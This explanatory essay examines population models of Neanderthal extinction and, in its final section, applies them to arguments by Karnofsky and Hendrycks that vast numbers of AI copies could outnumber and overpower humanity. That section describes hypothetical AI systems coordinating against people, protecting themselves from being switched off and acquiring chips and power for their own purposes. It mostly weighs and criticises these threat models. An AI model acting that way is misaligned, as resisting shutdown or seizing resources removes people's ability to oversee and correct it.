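The evidence for the Neanderthal side is also weak. The map for the last phase uses only five Neanderthal sites, and it is doubtful whether any Neanderthals were still alive then, since several late Iberian dates have not held up. When the cold-phase map was used to predict the locations of these five sites, four fell in the area that most versions of the map marked as suitable. But that area covered 57% of the region, so four or more of five randomly placed sites would fall there about 28% of the time. The published probability of 5.8% is the chance of all five falling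 there. The corresponding tests for modern humans, with 17 and 24 sites, are much stronger.

### Switching causes on and off

The climate physicist Axel Timmermann simulated the competition in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020). In his model, Neanderthals and modern humans eat the same food, interbreed at a low rate, and move across Eurasia as temperature, rainfall and vegetation change. He could turn abrupt climate change, interbreeding and competition on or off and compare each result with fossils, archaeological dates and genetic data.

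In Timmermann's simulations, rapid climate swings mattered in some regions, particularly northern Europe, but did not cause the overall extinction. Neanderthals died out at a realistic time only when he made modern humans considerably better at using scarce food. His conclusions differed slightly in a conference abstract from the same year, *Simulating Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann 2020), which described climate as having no discernible role and listed low levels of interbreeding alongside competition as a main cause.

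The modern human advantage was again an input, but Timmermann also ran the simulation with a smaller advantage, which makes the result more informative than one from a model with a fixed advantage. The result supports the claim that, if the rest of the model is right, a small advantage would not have been enough for modern humans to replace Neanderthals. One reason may be that a small advantage slows the spread of modern humans. If they were more mobile than the model assumes, a smaller advantage might have been enough.

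The simulation does not identify the source of modern humans' advantage. According to the IBS Center for Climate Physics, the South Korean institute that Timmermann directs, it could have been better hunting, resistance to disease or higher fertility. The institute presented the work as showing that only competition could explain the extinction, but the method cannot establish this, because switching causes off compares only the causes in the model. Timmermann's better argument was that Neanderthals had lived through even larger climate swings earlier and disappeared just as modern humans spread.

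### Prey and the length of the overlap

Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues estimated how much prey each of 16 European regions could support, using a vegetation model and the herbivores found at the region's sites. They compared these estimates with the dates, but did not simulate people. The estimate for medium-sized herbivores ranged from 104 kg per km² in Britain to 406 kg per km² in Mediterranean Iberia.

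Neanderthal tools lasted longer where the land could support more medium-sized herbivores, and differences in this capacity accounted for 32% to 82% of the variation between regions. The overlap with modern humans was also longer where small and medium-sized herbivores were more abundant, but its length showed no significant relationship with large herbivores. In regions without overlap, the estimated abundance of small, medium and large herbivores was lower by an average of 49%, 41% and 29%, respectively.

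Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues suggest that plentiful prey eased the competition, but the Lotka–Volterra model predicts little effect. If a region has twice as much prey, both carrying capacities double, but their ratio and the rate at which Neanderthals decline stay the same. At a decline of 0.2% a year, twice as many Neanderthals would last about 350 years longer, which is far too short to explain differences of several thousand years.

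The pattern fits more easily with models in which small populations are fragile. In poor regions, Neanderthals would have been few and scattered, so a bad century or the loss of neighbouring groups could have wiped them out before modern humans arrived. The pattern also fits incomplete niche overlap, if rich regions offered each population resources that the other used less. The team stresses that correlation does not establish cause, and it draws no conclusion about whether modern humans were superior.

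### The Cologne model of Iberia

*Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (December 2025), by researchers at the University of Cologne and their colleagues, combines habitat maps with simulated people. It builds on the maps in *Neanderthal to Anatomically Modern Human Transition* (2023). The team used 99 Neanderthal sites and 66 early Aurignacian sites to estimate how suitable each 20 km cell was for each population, from 0 to 1. Multiplying this score by a maximum density gives the cell's carrying capacity.

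The simulation then tracks individuals, who drift towards better land that is not too crowded and also move at random. Populations grow logistically, but with a strong Allee effect. In the paper's illustrated example, growth turns negative below about one person per 5,000 km².

The team first simulated Neanderthals alone from 50,000 to 38,000 years ago, with 1,000 runs for each of three scenarios.

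| Scenario | Maximum density per 100 km² | Maximum growth rate | Neanderthals in Iberia | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 people | 5% a year | about 2,000 to 3,000 | Survived both cold phases |
| Central | 2 people | 2% a year | about 500 to 1,500 | Survived both cold phases |
| Low | 1 person | 1% a year | about 100 | Died out in 10% of runs |

Climate alone did not eliminate the Neanderthals in the high and central scenarios, although their numbers fell by 40% or more in the second cold phase. Even in the low scenario, they died out in only one run in ten, but they fell below 50 people in 60% of runs and below 30 in 40%, usually in the first cold phase, around 48,000 years ago. The low scenario may also have too few Neanderthals. Iberia made up about 5% of their range, so even the lowest published total population, 5,000, would put about 250 there if they were evenly spread.

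The high scenario matched the distribution of Neanderthal sites best, but the researchers rejected it for the final period because such a population would have survived. They inferred that Neanderthal carrying capacity and growth must have declined before the extinction, and judged that the true values lay between those of the central and low scenarios. As with Flores's mortality figure, values inferred from the extinction cannot explain it. The simulation does not show what would have caused the decline.

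The researchers then added modern humans, starting on the Mediterranean coast of France 43,000 years ago. In the main simulation, the maximum density was 3 people per 100 km² for modern humans and 2 for Neanderthals, a 50% advantage on equally suitable land. The researchers nevertheless describe the maximum densities as similar and state that they did not assume lower ability in Neanderthals. Both populations had the same maximum growth rate.

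In the Lotka–Volterra model with complete niche overlap, a 50% advantage and growth of 2% a year would reduce the Neanderthals a thousandfold in about 700 years. In this simulation, modern humans increased from about 400 to nearly 1,700 by 41,000 years ago, but Neanderthals did not disappear. They still averaged about 600 in the cold phase that followed. The two populations lived mostly in different areas, and the published growth equation has no separate term for competition between them. The researchers say it is unwarranted to blame the extinction solely on the spread of modern humans, but this simulation is poorly suited to testing whether that spread alone caused it.

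The University of Cologne's *Study models the transition from Neanderthals to modern humans in Europe* reports that in most runs the two populations did not meet, but gives no exact proportion. Whether they met depended largely on whether enough Neanderthals survived until modern humans reached northern Spain, which in turn depended on the chosen densities and growth rates. The number of runs with a meeting therefore does not show how likely a meeting was in reality.

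Where the two populations met, mostly on the northern coast, the researchers set the probability of interbreeding at 1%. People of mixed ancestry then made up about 6% of the total population in the central scenario and less than 2% in the low one. The population sizes reported for the peak, about 240 mixed people out of 2,900, imply a share closer to 8%. Some accounts, including Nautilus' *Did Humans or Climate Push the Neanderthals Over the Edge*, mistakenly reported the 1% chance of mixing as the model's estimate. No Iberian fossil or genome yet shows whether the two populations interbred there.

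The model's geography has better support than its account of the extinction. It placed Neanderthals at Cardina-Salto do Boi, a Portuguese site that the researchers had left out when making the habitat map. Simulated modern humans also reached central Spain by about 38,000 years ago, and archaeologists have recently found a site there occupied from about 36,000 years ago. The evidence from Lapa do Picareiro, a disputed early modern human site near the Portuguese coast, is weaker because the simulation showed modern humans settling that part of the coast about 40,000 years ago only when the researchers added the site to the habitat map.

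## Whether population size alone can explain the extinction

In some models, Neanderthals die out because of competition, and in others because of the weaknesses of a small population. Researchers therefore disagree about whether small numbers were themselves a cause of the extinction or only a result of other causes.

### A survey of specialists

Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, carried out the first survey on the question. They emailed 622 researchers listed as corresponding authors on recent journal articles that mentioned Neanderthals and received 176 replies, a response rate of 29.2% excluding undelivered invitations. They found more respondents through Twitter and analysed answers from 216 people. Each respondent scored 11 possible causes of the Neanderthals' disappearance from 0 to 6, according to how much each had contributed.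 The team averaged the scores within three groups.

| Group | Average | Scores for each cause |
|---|---|---|
| Demography | 3.41 | Population size 4.44, inbreeding 3.12, chance variation in births and deaths 3.03, Allee effects 2.74 |
| Environment | 3.08 | Climate 3.20, epidemics 2.76 |
| Competition (modern human advantages) | 2.40 | Social 3.19, economic 2.63, technological 2.60, cognitive 2.19, bodily 1.51 |

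The full title's claim of an emerging consensus that demography was the main factor is stronger than these scores support. An average of 3.41 is only slightly above the middle of the scale. A single survey also cannot show that a view is emerging, and Vaesen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not track opinion over time. Leiden University (2021) announced that most respondents thought demography was the main cause, but they had scored each cause separately and had not been asked to choose a main one.

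Demography ranked first only because of population size. The other three demographic causes average 2.96, slightly below environment. Averaging also understates support for competition. A respondent who was certain that modern humans won only through better social networks might score that advantage 6 and the other four 0, giving competition an average of just 1.2.

Nor did the respondents treat the groups as rivals. Those who gave demography high scores were no less likely to give competition high scores.

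The team also tested whether opinions about Neanderthals followed political attitudes, as some archaeologists suspect, and found no reliable link. Six weeks later, in *Author Correction*, Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt reworded their account of that suspicion without changing any results. They had originally written that Thomas Wynn and colleagues claimed modern humans were markedly more sophisticated thinkers, but corrected this to say that Wynn and colleagues claimed only that the difference was large enough for natural selection to act on. This is a much weaker claim, because selection can act on a difference of a few per cent in the number of surviving children, which could easily leave no trace in the archaeology.

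### Whether small numbers are a separate cause

It is unclear what respondents meant by "population size". Extinction is a fall in population size to zero, so respondents who gave it a high score might have been identifying a cause or merely describing what happened. The philosophers Adrian Currie and Andra Meneganzin made this point in 2022, while arguing more broadly that demography alone cannot explain an extinction.

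Currie and Meneganzin count something as a cause if changing it would have changed the outcome. Small numbers meet this test, since a larger or better-connected Neanderthal population might have survived, or died out later. But for a factor to be a separate cause, it must also be possible, at least in principle, to change it alone. They argue that population size doesn't meet this condition, because a larger Neanderthal population would have required more game, better ways of catching it or fewer competitors, and those are changes in environment or competition.

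They compare this with the Black Death, which spread quickly in Europe partly because people lived close together. They lived close together because they had moved into towns, so it would be a mistake to list crowding and the growth of towns as independent causes of the epidemic.

Currie and Meneganzin applied the argument to three models:

- In the fertility model by Degioanni and colleagues, fewer births to young mothers cause the decline. Something must have lowered those births after hundreds of thousands of years, and the team itself pointed to food shortage.
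- In the neutral model by Kolodny and Feldman, migrants keep arriving from Africa. Currie and Meneganzin trace the result to Africa having room for more bands, which is a fact about the environment. This is not quite right, since with one-way migration the outcome does not depend on the number of African bands, but whatever kept Neanderthals out of Africa would also be a matter of environment or competition.
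- In the small-population model, small groups die out by themselves, and Currie and Meneganzin ask why they were small. Repeated cold phases may have kept them small, or the Neanderthal way of life may have supported only a few people.

They add that small numbers do not doom a species. Mountain gorillas have declined for about 100,000 years and have survived thousands of generations at very low numbers. Conservationists worry about them now because people have recently hunted them and taken over their habitat. On this view, the Neanderthals' low numbers were a background condition, and whatever changed explains their extinction.

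Currie and Meneganzin allow one exception. A population can die out through a run of bad luck in births and deaths, which need not involve competition or the environment. They would call that explanation neutral rather than demographic. A demographic model describes births, deaths, numbers and movement, while a neutral model assumes that members of the two populations do not differ in ability. The competition equations with unequal carrying capacities are demographic but not neutral.

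Kolodny and Feldman presented their model as a null hypothesis, as did *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*. In an experiment, the null hypothesis is that random noise could have produced the result, and researchers have to rule that out before they credit the treatment. A neutral model of extinction instead proposes a particular history, with its own assumptions about migration or group size. Currie and Meneganzin therefore see no reason to accept it until someone disproves it. They also argue that it isn't simpler, since an explanation that relies only on climate also has a single cause.

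### Vaesen's reply

In a 2023 reply, Krist Vaesen accepted that some of the criticism might be correct. He agreed that a lasting fall in fertility usually needs a further cause, though he noted that a harmful mutation could also spread through a small population by chance. But he argued that the criticism did not apply to the small-population model, which he and his co-authors had offered as an alternative to two specific explanations, long-term climate change and Neanderthal inferiority to modern humans. They had never claimed that Neanderthals were unaffected by weather, predators or conflict with one another. They also wrote in their title that small numbers "might" be sufficient, so the model describes a possible history and leaves open whether competition or climate sped up the extinction.

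This defence works for the limited claim that neither modern humans nor long-term climate change is strictly necessary for an extinction, since the simulated groups died out without either.

Whether small size can be a separate cause depends on how long the population stays small. An earthquake or a bad winter could halve a population without changing its food supply or its rivals. Its small size would then be a separate cause of anything that followed, and could be fatal if there were a strong Allee effect. Otherwise, the population would recover. In the logistic equation, a population that can grow by up to 2% a year goes from half its carrying capacity to 90% in about 110 years. Neanderthals had been few for hundreds of thousands of years, so something must have kept their carrying capacity low, and here Currie and Meneganzin are right.

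*Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* suggests that Neanderthal numbers became small because the population was already declining for demographic reasons, which resulted in a low carrying capacity and slow growth. This reverses the cause and effect in the paper's own equations, where carrying capacity and growth rate are inputs that determine population size. Amadei and colleagues, who proposed genetic dilution, are more cautious and accept that demographic effects cannot be fully separated from those of the environment and of contact with modern humans.

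Vaesen also defended the model as the simplest explanation, arguing that it relies on fewer disputed causes. Hardly anyone disputes that many Neanderthals lived in small, poorly connected groups. However, the model also relies on an Allee effect of unknown strength, and the Goyet genome makes it less certain that the last Neanderthals in western Europe were so isolated. This argument therefore gives little reason to treat the model as the default.

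### Many models and one event

Models that assume quite different causes can all produce the right extinction date. For each of five explanations, the table gives a setting under which the Neanderthals disappear, or nearly disappear, in about 5,000 years.

| Explanation | Setting that takes about 5,000 years |
|---|---|
| More surviving children | Modern humans gain 0.14% a year on Neanderthals |
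| Higher carrying capacity, same niche | A 7% advantage, if both populations can grow by up to 2% a year |
| Lower fertility, no rival | 8% fewer births to the youngest mothers |
| Chance among 100 equal bands | Each territory changes hands every 70 years |
| Genetic dilution | Newcomers make up 10% of breeding adults every 100 years |

This agreement is not evidence for any of these models. Each has at least one parameter that the modeller can adjust because no measurement fixes it. The models have to match only a single event with an uncertain date, so some value of that parameter will nearly always fit.

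Most of the models have several free parameters, so the extinction date cannot determine their values even within one explanation. In the second row, the replacement time depends only on the maximum growth rate multiplied by the percentage advantage in carrying capacity. Growth of 1% a year with a 14% advantage gives the same replacement time as growth of 3.5% with a 4% advantage. *Virtual Neanderthals*, a Leiden University study that simulates Neanderthal life, calls this over-parameterisation, meaning that the model contains elements that the data do not constrain.

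Present measurements of population size are too imprecise to settle whether it alone can explain the extinction. When the Cologne researchers scaled published estimates for the whole species down to Iberia, their results ranged from 250 to 7,500 Neanderthals.

A stronger test relies on evidence that was not used to adjust the model. A gradual genetic decline should have left more harmful mutations in late genomes than in early ones, but Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no significant increase. The dilution and chance explanations also lead to predictions about people of mixed ancestry and caves that changed hands repeatedly, but the evidence so far gives them little support.

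### Farmers and hunter-gatherers

The spread of farming is a better-documented replacement. Farmers from Anatolia and the Aegean began to move into Europe about 8,600 years ago and met hunter-gatherers, who were also modern humans. Archaeologists can usually tell the two ways of life apart, the dates are more precise than those for the last Neanderthals, and there are many more genomes. Farming also spread in several parts of the world, so researchers can compare cases.

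Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, fitted a version of the competition equations to radiocarbon dates from three regions. With H for hunter-gatherers and F for farmers, the equations are:

dH/dt = g₁H(1 − H/K₁) − d₁HF

dF/dt = g₂F(1 − F/K₂) − d₂HF + ηd₁HF

Here g₁ and g₂ are growth rates, and g₂ includes farmers arriving from elsewhere. The terms with d₁ and d₂ are each group's losses from contact with the other, whether through violence, disease, lost land or people moving away. A share η of the hunter-gatherers lost this way become farmers.

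The team used approximate Bayesian computation to match the equations to the rise and fall in the number of dates for each group.

| Region | Dates used | Farmers outnumber hunter-gatherers after | Hunter-gatherers disappear after | Runs in which they disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 69 | 175 years | 341 years | about 98% |
| Kyushu, Japan | 58 | 417 years | 523 years | 100% |
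| Denmark | 102 | 458 years | 735 years | 45% |

In all three regions, the best fits start with about one farmer for every seven hunter-gatherers. The farmers overtook the hunter-gatherers because their population grew faster, more farmers kept arriving, and farming could support more people on the same land. Modern humans could have been just as outnumbered when they first met Neanderthals and still have replaced them.

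The fitting problem remains, however. To save computing time, Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues considered only cases in which farmers survive in the long term, so the model does not test whether they would. Most of the estimated growth rates and losses also have wide ranges, because slow growth among hunter-gatherers can have much the same effect as heavy losses to farmers. The team suggests applying the equations to Neanderthals and modern humans, but warns that the result depends on how precise the data are. They discarded any date with a standard error above 120 years, which would exclude many dates from the time of the last Neanderthals.

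### Large numbers and partial overlap

Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, studied farmers and hunter-gatherers using 67 ancient genomes from Anatolia to central Europe. They used the same kind of map simulation that some of the team later applied to Neanderthals. North-west of the southern Balkans, they estimated a competition coefficient of about 0.2, so five farmers slowed the growth of hunter-gatherers as much as one extra hunter-gatherer would. They also estimated that the effective population size of farmers was three to seven times that of hunter-gatherers, with an average of five. The two groups lived side by side for many generations, and in some places for thousands of years.

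These figures are consistent with each other. In the Lotka–Volterra model, hunter-gatherers disappear if the competition coefficient multiplied by the ratio of carrying capacities is more than 1. Here the product is 0.2 × 5 = 1. Close to that threshold, the decline is very slow. With the average estimated coefficient of 0.23 and the simulation's growth rate, a thousandfold decline takes nearly 6,000 years, or somewhat less if hunter-gatherers also join the farmers. If the niches had overlapped completely, it would have taken only about 200 years.

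The match with the threshold results partly from the method. Tsoupas and colleagues kept only the runs, about 4% of the total, in which both groups were present at the places and dates of the genomes and the hunter-gatherers had died out by the end. A product slightly above 1 is the simplest way to meet both conditions.

The fivefold ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ranges the team allowed for the two population sizes already implied an average ratio of 5.1, and a 90% chance of one between three and seven, before any comparison with the genomes. The low coefficient has better support, because the team began by allowing any value from 0 to 1 and the exploratory runs pointed to values between 0.15 and 0.37. But this estimate depends on the ratio. If farmers had been only twice as numerous, the coefficient would have had to exceed 0.5 for competition to eliminate the hunter-gatherers.

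The same calculation shows how much the two populations' use of resources must overlap for modern humans to replace Neanderthals through an advantage in numbers. The table gives the lowest competition coefficient at which this would happen, assuming that both populations could grow by up to 2% a year and that modern humans had already filled the land.

| Modern human carrying capacity, compared with Neanderthals | To replace them eventually | Within 5,000 years | Within 500 years |
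|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.54 |
| 2 times | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 5 times | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 10 times | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

A large enough numerical advantage can eliminate a rival that lives mostly on different resources. If modern humans could support ten times as many people as Neanderthals could, as the site counts from south-western France might suggest, even a competition coefficient of 0.11 would have been enough to drive Neanderthals extinct.

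Farmers probably had a large numerical advantage over hunter-gatherers but a small overlap with them, because farmers grew their food and often settled on land that hunter-gatherers used little. Neanderthals and modern humans hunted the same animals, which suggests a much higher coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.8, a fivefold advantage would have reduced the Neanderthals a thousandfold in little more than a century once modern humans had filled a region. That is far too fast to fit the long overlap on the lower Danube.

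## Whether numbers of copies could decide a contest between AI and humans

In the Lotka–Volterra model, one population can replace another whose members are just as capable if the two need the same resources and the first can reach much larger numbers. Some writers have made a similar argument about AI. A trained AI model is a computer file, so its developer can run as many copies as the available chips allow. If each copy could do roughly what a skilled person can, hundreds of millions of them might overpower humanity even if none was cleverer than a human.

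### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. He thought the danger didn't depend on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), which others had concentrated on. He imagined an AI system that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, and asked how many copies its developer could run.

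The chips used to train an AI model could run a very large number of copies of it, because training takes far more computing power than running one copy. Suppose that training takes a year and uses 300 million times as much computing power as running one copy for a year. The same chips can then run 300 million copies. Karnofsky used a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate that there could be several hundred million copies, equal to about 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, which might bring their numbers into the billions.

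In this essay, Karnofsky assumed rather than argued that AI systems would turn against people. He also assumed that they would coordinate with one another, and asked whether they could win.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reached a similar worry by arguing from natural selection, which needs only three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all three, since companies build new models from old ones and copy the successful designs. Selection would then favour traits that help a model spread, including ones that harm people, without any plan or hostile intent. He also stressed speed, because a human generation takes about 20 years, while a computer can copy a model almost immediately. This is only partly an argument from numbers, because Hendrycks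 also expects AI systems to become far more capable than humans.

Hendrycks compares humanity's future position with that of tigers and gorillas, which are stronger than people but now depend on them for survival. Karnofsky compares AI with a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack civilisation over the internet. Neither argument relies on the Neanderthals, though they would suit Karnofsky's better than gorillas would, since Neanderthals and modern humans may have had similar abilities. They would still be a weak precedent, because nobody has shown that modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals when the two met.

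### How many copies the chips could run

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, has made several estimates of how many AI workers existing or planned hardware could support. Its October 2025 *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that a company like OpenAI could deploy about 7 million, with a 90% range of 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covered only tasks that AI could already do.

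Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents, each a continuously running session of a model, could run on the chips made worldwide from 2025 to 2027. The supply of high-bandwidth memory is the main limit on chip production, so they estimated the number of chips from projected memory shipments, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. With today's most capable models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent can run for 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so this is equivalent to roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. With a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls an upper bound.

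Karnofsky expected several hundred million copies in about 2036, so the hardware is arriving sooner than he assumed. But these agents would run on chips that belong to many competing companies, and an agent can match a person's hours without matching their work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models some of their group's own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and marked the results as they would mark a colleague's. The two best models averaged 65%. As of late 2026, then, AI does not meet Karnofsky's condition that each copy can do whatever a remote worker can.

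### The replacement-time formula for copies

The formula used earlier for Neanderthals, t = ln(X)/s, gives the time for the ratio of two populations to change by a factor of X. The human population grows by less than 1% a year, so s depends almost entirely on how fast AI grows. If AI capacity is multiplied by G each year, s is ln(G).

The value of G depends on what is counted. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for much of the difference. The larger figure comes from an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed, described in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold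 a year since 2022. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate, the total in use would eventually grow at the same rate.

| What grows | Growth | Time to double | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
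| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold a year | 5.5 months | 4.5 years |
| Total computing capacity since 2022 | 3.3-fold a year | 7 months | 5.8 years |
| Computing power of new chips | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Modern humans relative to Neanderthals | 0.14% a year | 500 years | 5,000 years |

The rate in the first row is about a thousand times the rate in the last. Epoch AI does not expect the first row's pace to continue, and there is good reason to doubt that it will. Sustaining it for 4.5 years would take about 76 times as much computing capacity, with each unit of that capacity running 13 times as many agents.

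The world has about 8.3 billion people. Starting from 33 million to 167 million, the number of AI agents would reach one per person in roughly three years if it grew 4.6-fold a year, or in four to six years if it grew 2.5-fold a year. As with the Neanderthals, the starting number matters little. The top of Epoch AI's 2025 range is 750 times the bottom, but at the faster rate the number of agents would grow that much in just over four years. These times would be shorter if AI agents sped up the growth of capacity, as Karnofsky expected, and longer if each new model needed more computing power per copy.

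However, the rates in the table describe the growth of AI's carrying capacity, not how quickly AI would displace people. Modern humans' growth rate depended on births and deaths, but a developer can copy a model very quickly, so the supply of chips limits the number of copies. On land that was already full, more modern humans meant fewer Neanderthals, whereas the number of AI agents could rise a thousandfold without the number of people falling.

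### Whether AI and humans need the same resources

In the Lotka–Volterra model, AI can exclude humans only if the competition coefficient is greater than the human carrying capacity divided by that of AI. If we take today's population as the human carrying capacity, Li and Bye's estimates give a threshold of about 50 to 250, meaning that each agent would have to hold back human population growth as much as 50 to 250 additional people would. If the number of agents rose a thousandfold, the threshold would fall to between 0.05 and 0.25, so even a small overlap in the resources that AI and humans use could be dangerous.

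Nobody has measured this coefficient, but it is probably tiny at present. People need food, water and homes, while AI needs chips, electricity and cooling. But both use power, land and water, which a large enough expansion of data centres could make scarce. More efficient chips would lower the coefficient because each agent would use less, so growth from efficiency would add much less pressure than growth from new data centres.

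AI and humans compete most directly for paid work, and Hendrycks treats automation as a sign that selection favours AI. But unlike a band that loses its hunting ground, someone who loses a job to AI may find other work, own a share of the companies that profit, or receive support from the state. A large fall in human incomes could still do great harm. The effect on population is harder to predict, because the competition equations assume that more resources lead to faster population growth, whereas birth rates today tend to fall as countries become richer.

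The coefficient might even be negative. If AI helps people grow more food or treat more diseases, each agent raises the number of people the world can support. People in turn build the chips that allow more agents to run. Ecologists call this mutualism, and it describes the present relationship better than competition does. That relationship could change if AI systems began to acquire resources for their own purposes.

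Competitive exclusion applies much more closely to competition between AI models than to competition between AI and humans. AI models run on the same chips, so their niches overlap almost completely, and companies can replace one with another within days. If the number of copies of one model grows 3.5% more than its rival's in each round of copying, the ratio between them changes a thousandfold in about 200 rounds. The Neanderthal calculation covers the same number of generations, which took 5,000 years, but 200 rounds of copying would take less than seven months if each took a day.

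At present, companies and their customers choose which models to run. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where Chrome spread because people preferred it and Internet Explorer disappeared. A useful model spreads for the same reason, but so does one that only appears useful. His argument is strongest here, because even a small bias in what users reward could quickly change which kinds of model are common. But it concerns which AI systems prevail over others, and showing that the winners would displace people requires a further argument.

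### Who controls the chips

People decide how many copies of an AI can run, because they own the data centres, make the chips and supply the electricity. Neanderthals had no such control over how many modern humans the land could support. AI chips are also concentrated in a few countries. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

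Numbers are a poor predictor of who will win a contest when one side controls the other's food supply. Chickens outnumber people about three to one, but only because people breed and feed them, and their numbers give them no power. The comparison is unfair to Karnofsky's argument in one respect, since his AI systems have human skills, which chickens lack.

Karnofsky considered the objection that people could switch off the servers. He accepted that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but thought a large population of them would probably find a way to protect itself. His argument depends largely on this claim, which numbers alone do not establish. If people can still shut down an AI population, they set its carrying capacity, however large the population is. Once AI systems controlled enough chips and power for themselves, the competition models would describe their position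 much better.

People could also lose some of this control gradually, by coming to depend on AI. If agents did most of the work in hospitals, banks and power companies, switching them off would do great harm. That would limit people's choices even though they still owned the machines. Numbers matter here because more agents do more of the work, but the harm from a shutdown depends on what the agents do and how easily people could take over.

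Demand sets another limit, since companies buy chips only if they expect someone to pay for the work. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Li and Bye are less certain that this will last. At current prices, the computing capacity in their projection would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year even if only 20% of it served paying customers. On recent trends, the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Prices may well drop, but if revenue fell too far short, companies would probably buy fewer chips and the growth in the table would slow.

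### Shared goals and shared failures

Modern humans did not need a common plan to replace Neanderthals. In the competition models, each band looks after itself, and the outcome follows from births, deaths and food. Karnofsky's argument, by contrast, requires AI systems to act together. When he considered whether rival companies and governments would balance one another, he answered, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." That is true only if the AI systems are on the same side. If half of them worked faithfully for people, it would be wrong to count them all against humans.

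Copies of one model would not necessarily share a goal. They have the same training and would tend to respond in the same way to the same situation, but their users give them different instructions and information, and two copies may work for rival companies. Copies that behave alike also need not be loyal to one another, since two identical copies could compete for the same contract.

The two arguments are in some tension. Karnofsky's works best if the copies are alike, because similar systems with similar goals would cooperate more easily. Hendrycks's depends on variation, since selection cannot favour one kind of model over another if they are all the same. Both could apply to a world with a few widely copied models, but competition among those models would make them less likely to act together.

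*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied cooperative teams in which developers had trained each agent individually to behave well. On software and consulting tasks, the teams could act less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but making one agent responsible for safety did.

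The study shows that a group can behave differently from its members, and that good individual training may not be enough. It also counts against assuming that a large population of agents would automatically work well together. Poor coordination looks like weak protection for humans, however, since a simple change in how the team was organised largely dealt with the problem. These teams were working for people, so the study does not test whether AI systems would join forces against them.

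Copies also share weaknesses. Hendrycks points out that farmers plant different varieties of seed so that one disease cannot destroy a whole field. A million copies of one model resemble a field planted with a single variety. A flaw that makes one copy misread a situation would probably affect the others too, and a faulty update could reach all of them on the same day.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If n copies make errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their answers reduces random error only as much as averaging this number of independent answers:

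n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.01 between copies, a million copies are worth about 100 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 10. This is similar to the difference between census size and effective population size. The comparison applies to judgement and shared mistakes, but a million copies still provide a million workers for tasks that only need more labour.

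In other ways, copies are much less fragile than a small human population. They don't need partners, cannot suffer from inbreeding and have no minimum group size. Copies fail together, so numbers protect AI less than they appear to, but a shared failure need not be permanent. If a power cut stops every copy, the developer can restart them from the stored file, whereas a Neanderthal group that died out could not be brought back.

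### Numbers against ability

In the random-walk models, numbers could make up for a slight disadvantage in each contest but rarely for a large one. Recent AI research gives some idea of which kinds of ability many copies can replace.

The most striking success from running many AI agents at once came in September 2026, when OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work in total, which would take one agent about 100 years of running continuously.

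Mathematics suits large groups because a computer can check a proof. If each agent has a small chance p of finding the answer independently, the chance that at least one of n agents finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If only one agent needs to succeed, a group of 10,000 agents that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance will succeed 63% of the time. If each has a 1 in 10 million chance, the group will succeed only 0.1% of the time. Numbers can therefore make a rare success likely, but only if each agent is good enough to have a reasonable chance. These figures assume that the agents' attempts are independent, so copies that try the same ideas have a lower combined chance.

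The Navier–Stokes result does not show how many agents were necessary, since that would require a comparison with smaller groups. Live Science reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method for the problem after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea and the number of agents mattered mainly for carrying it out.

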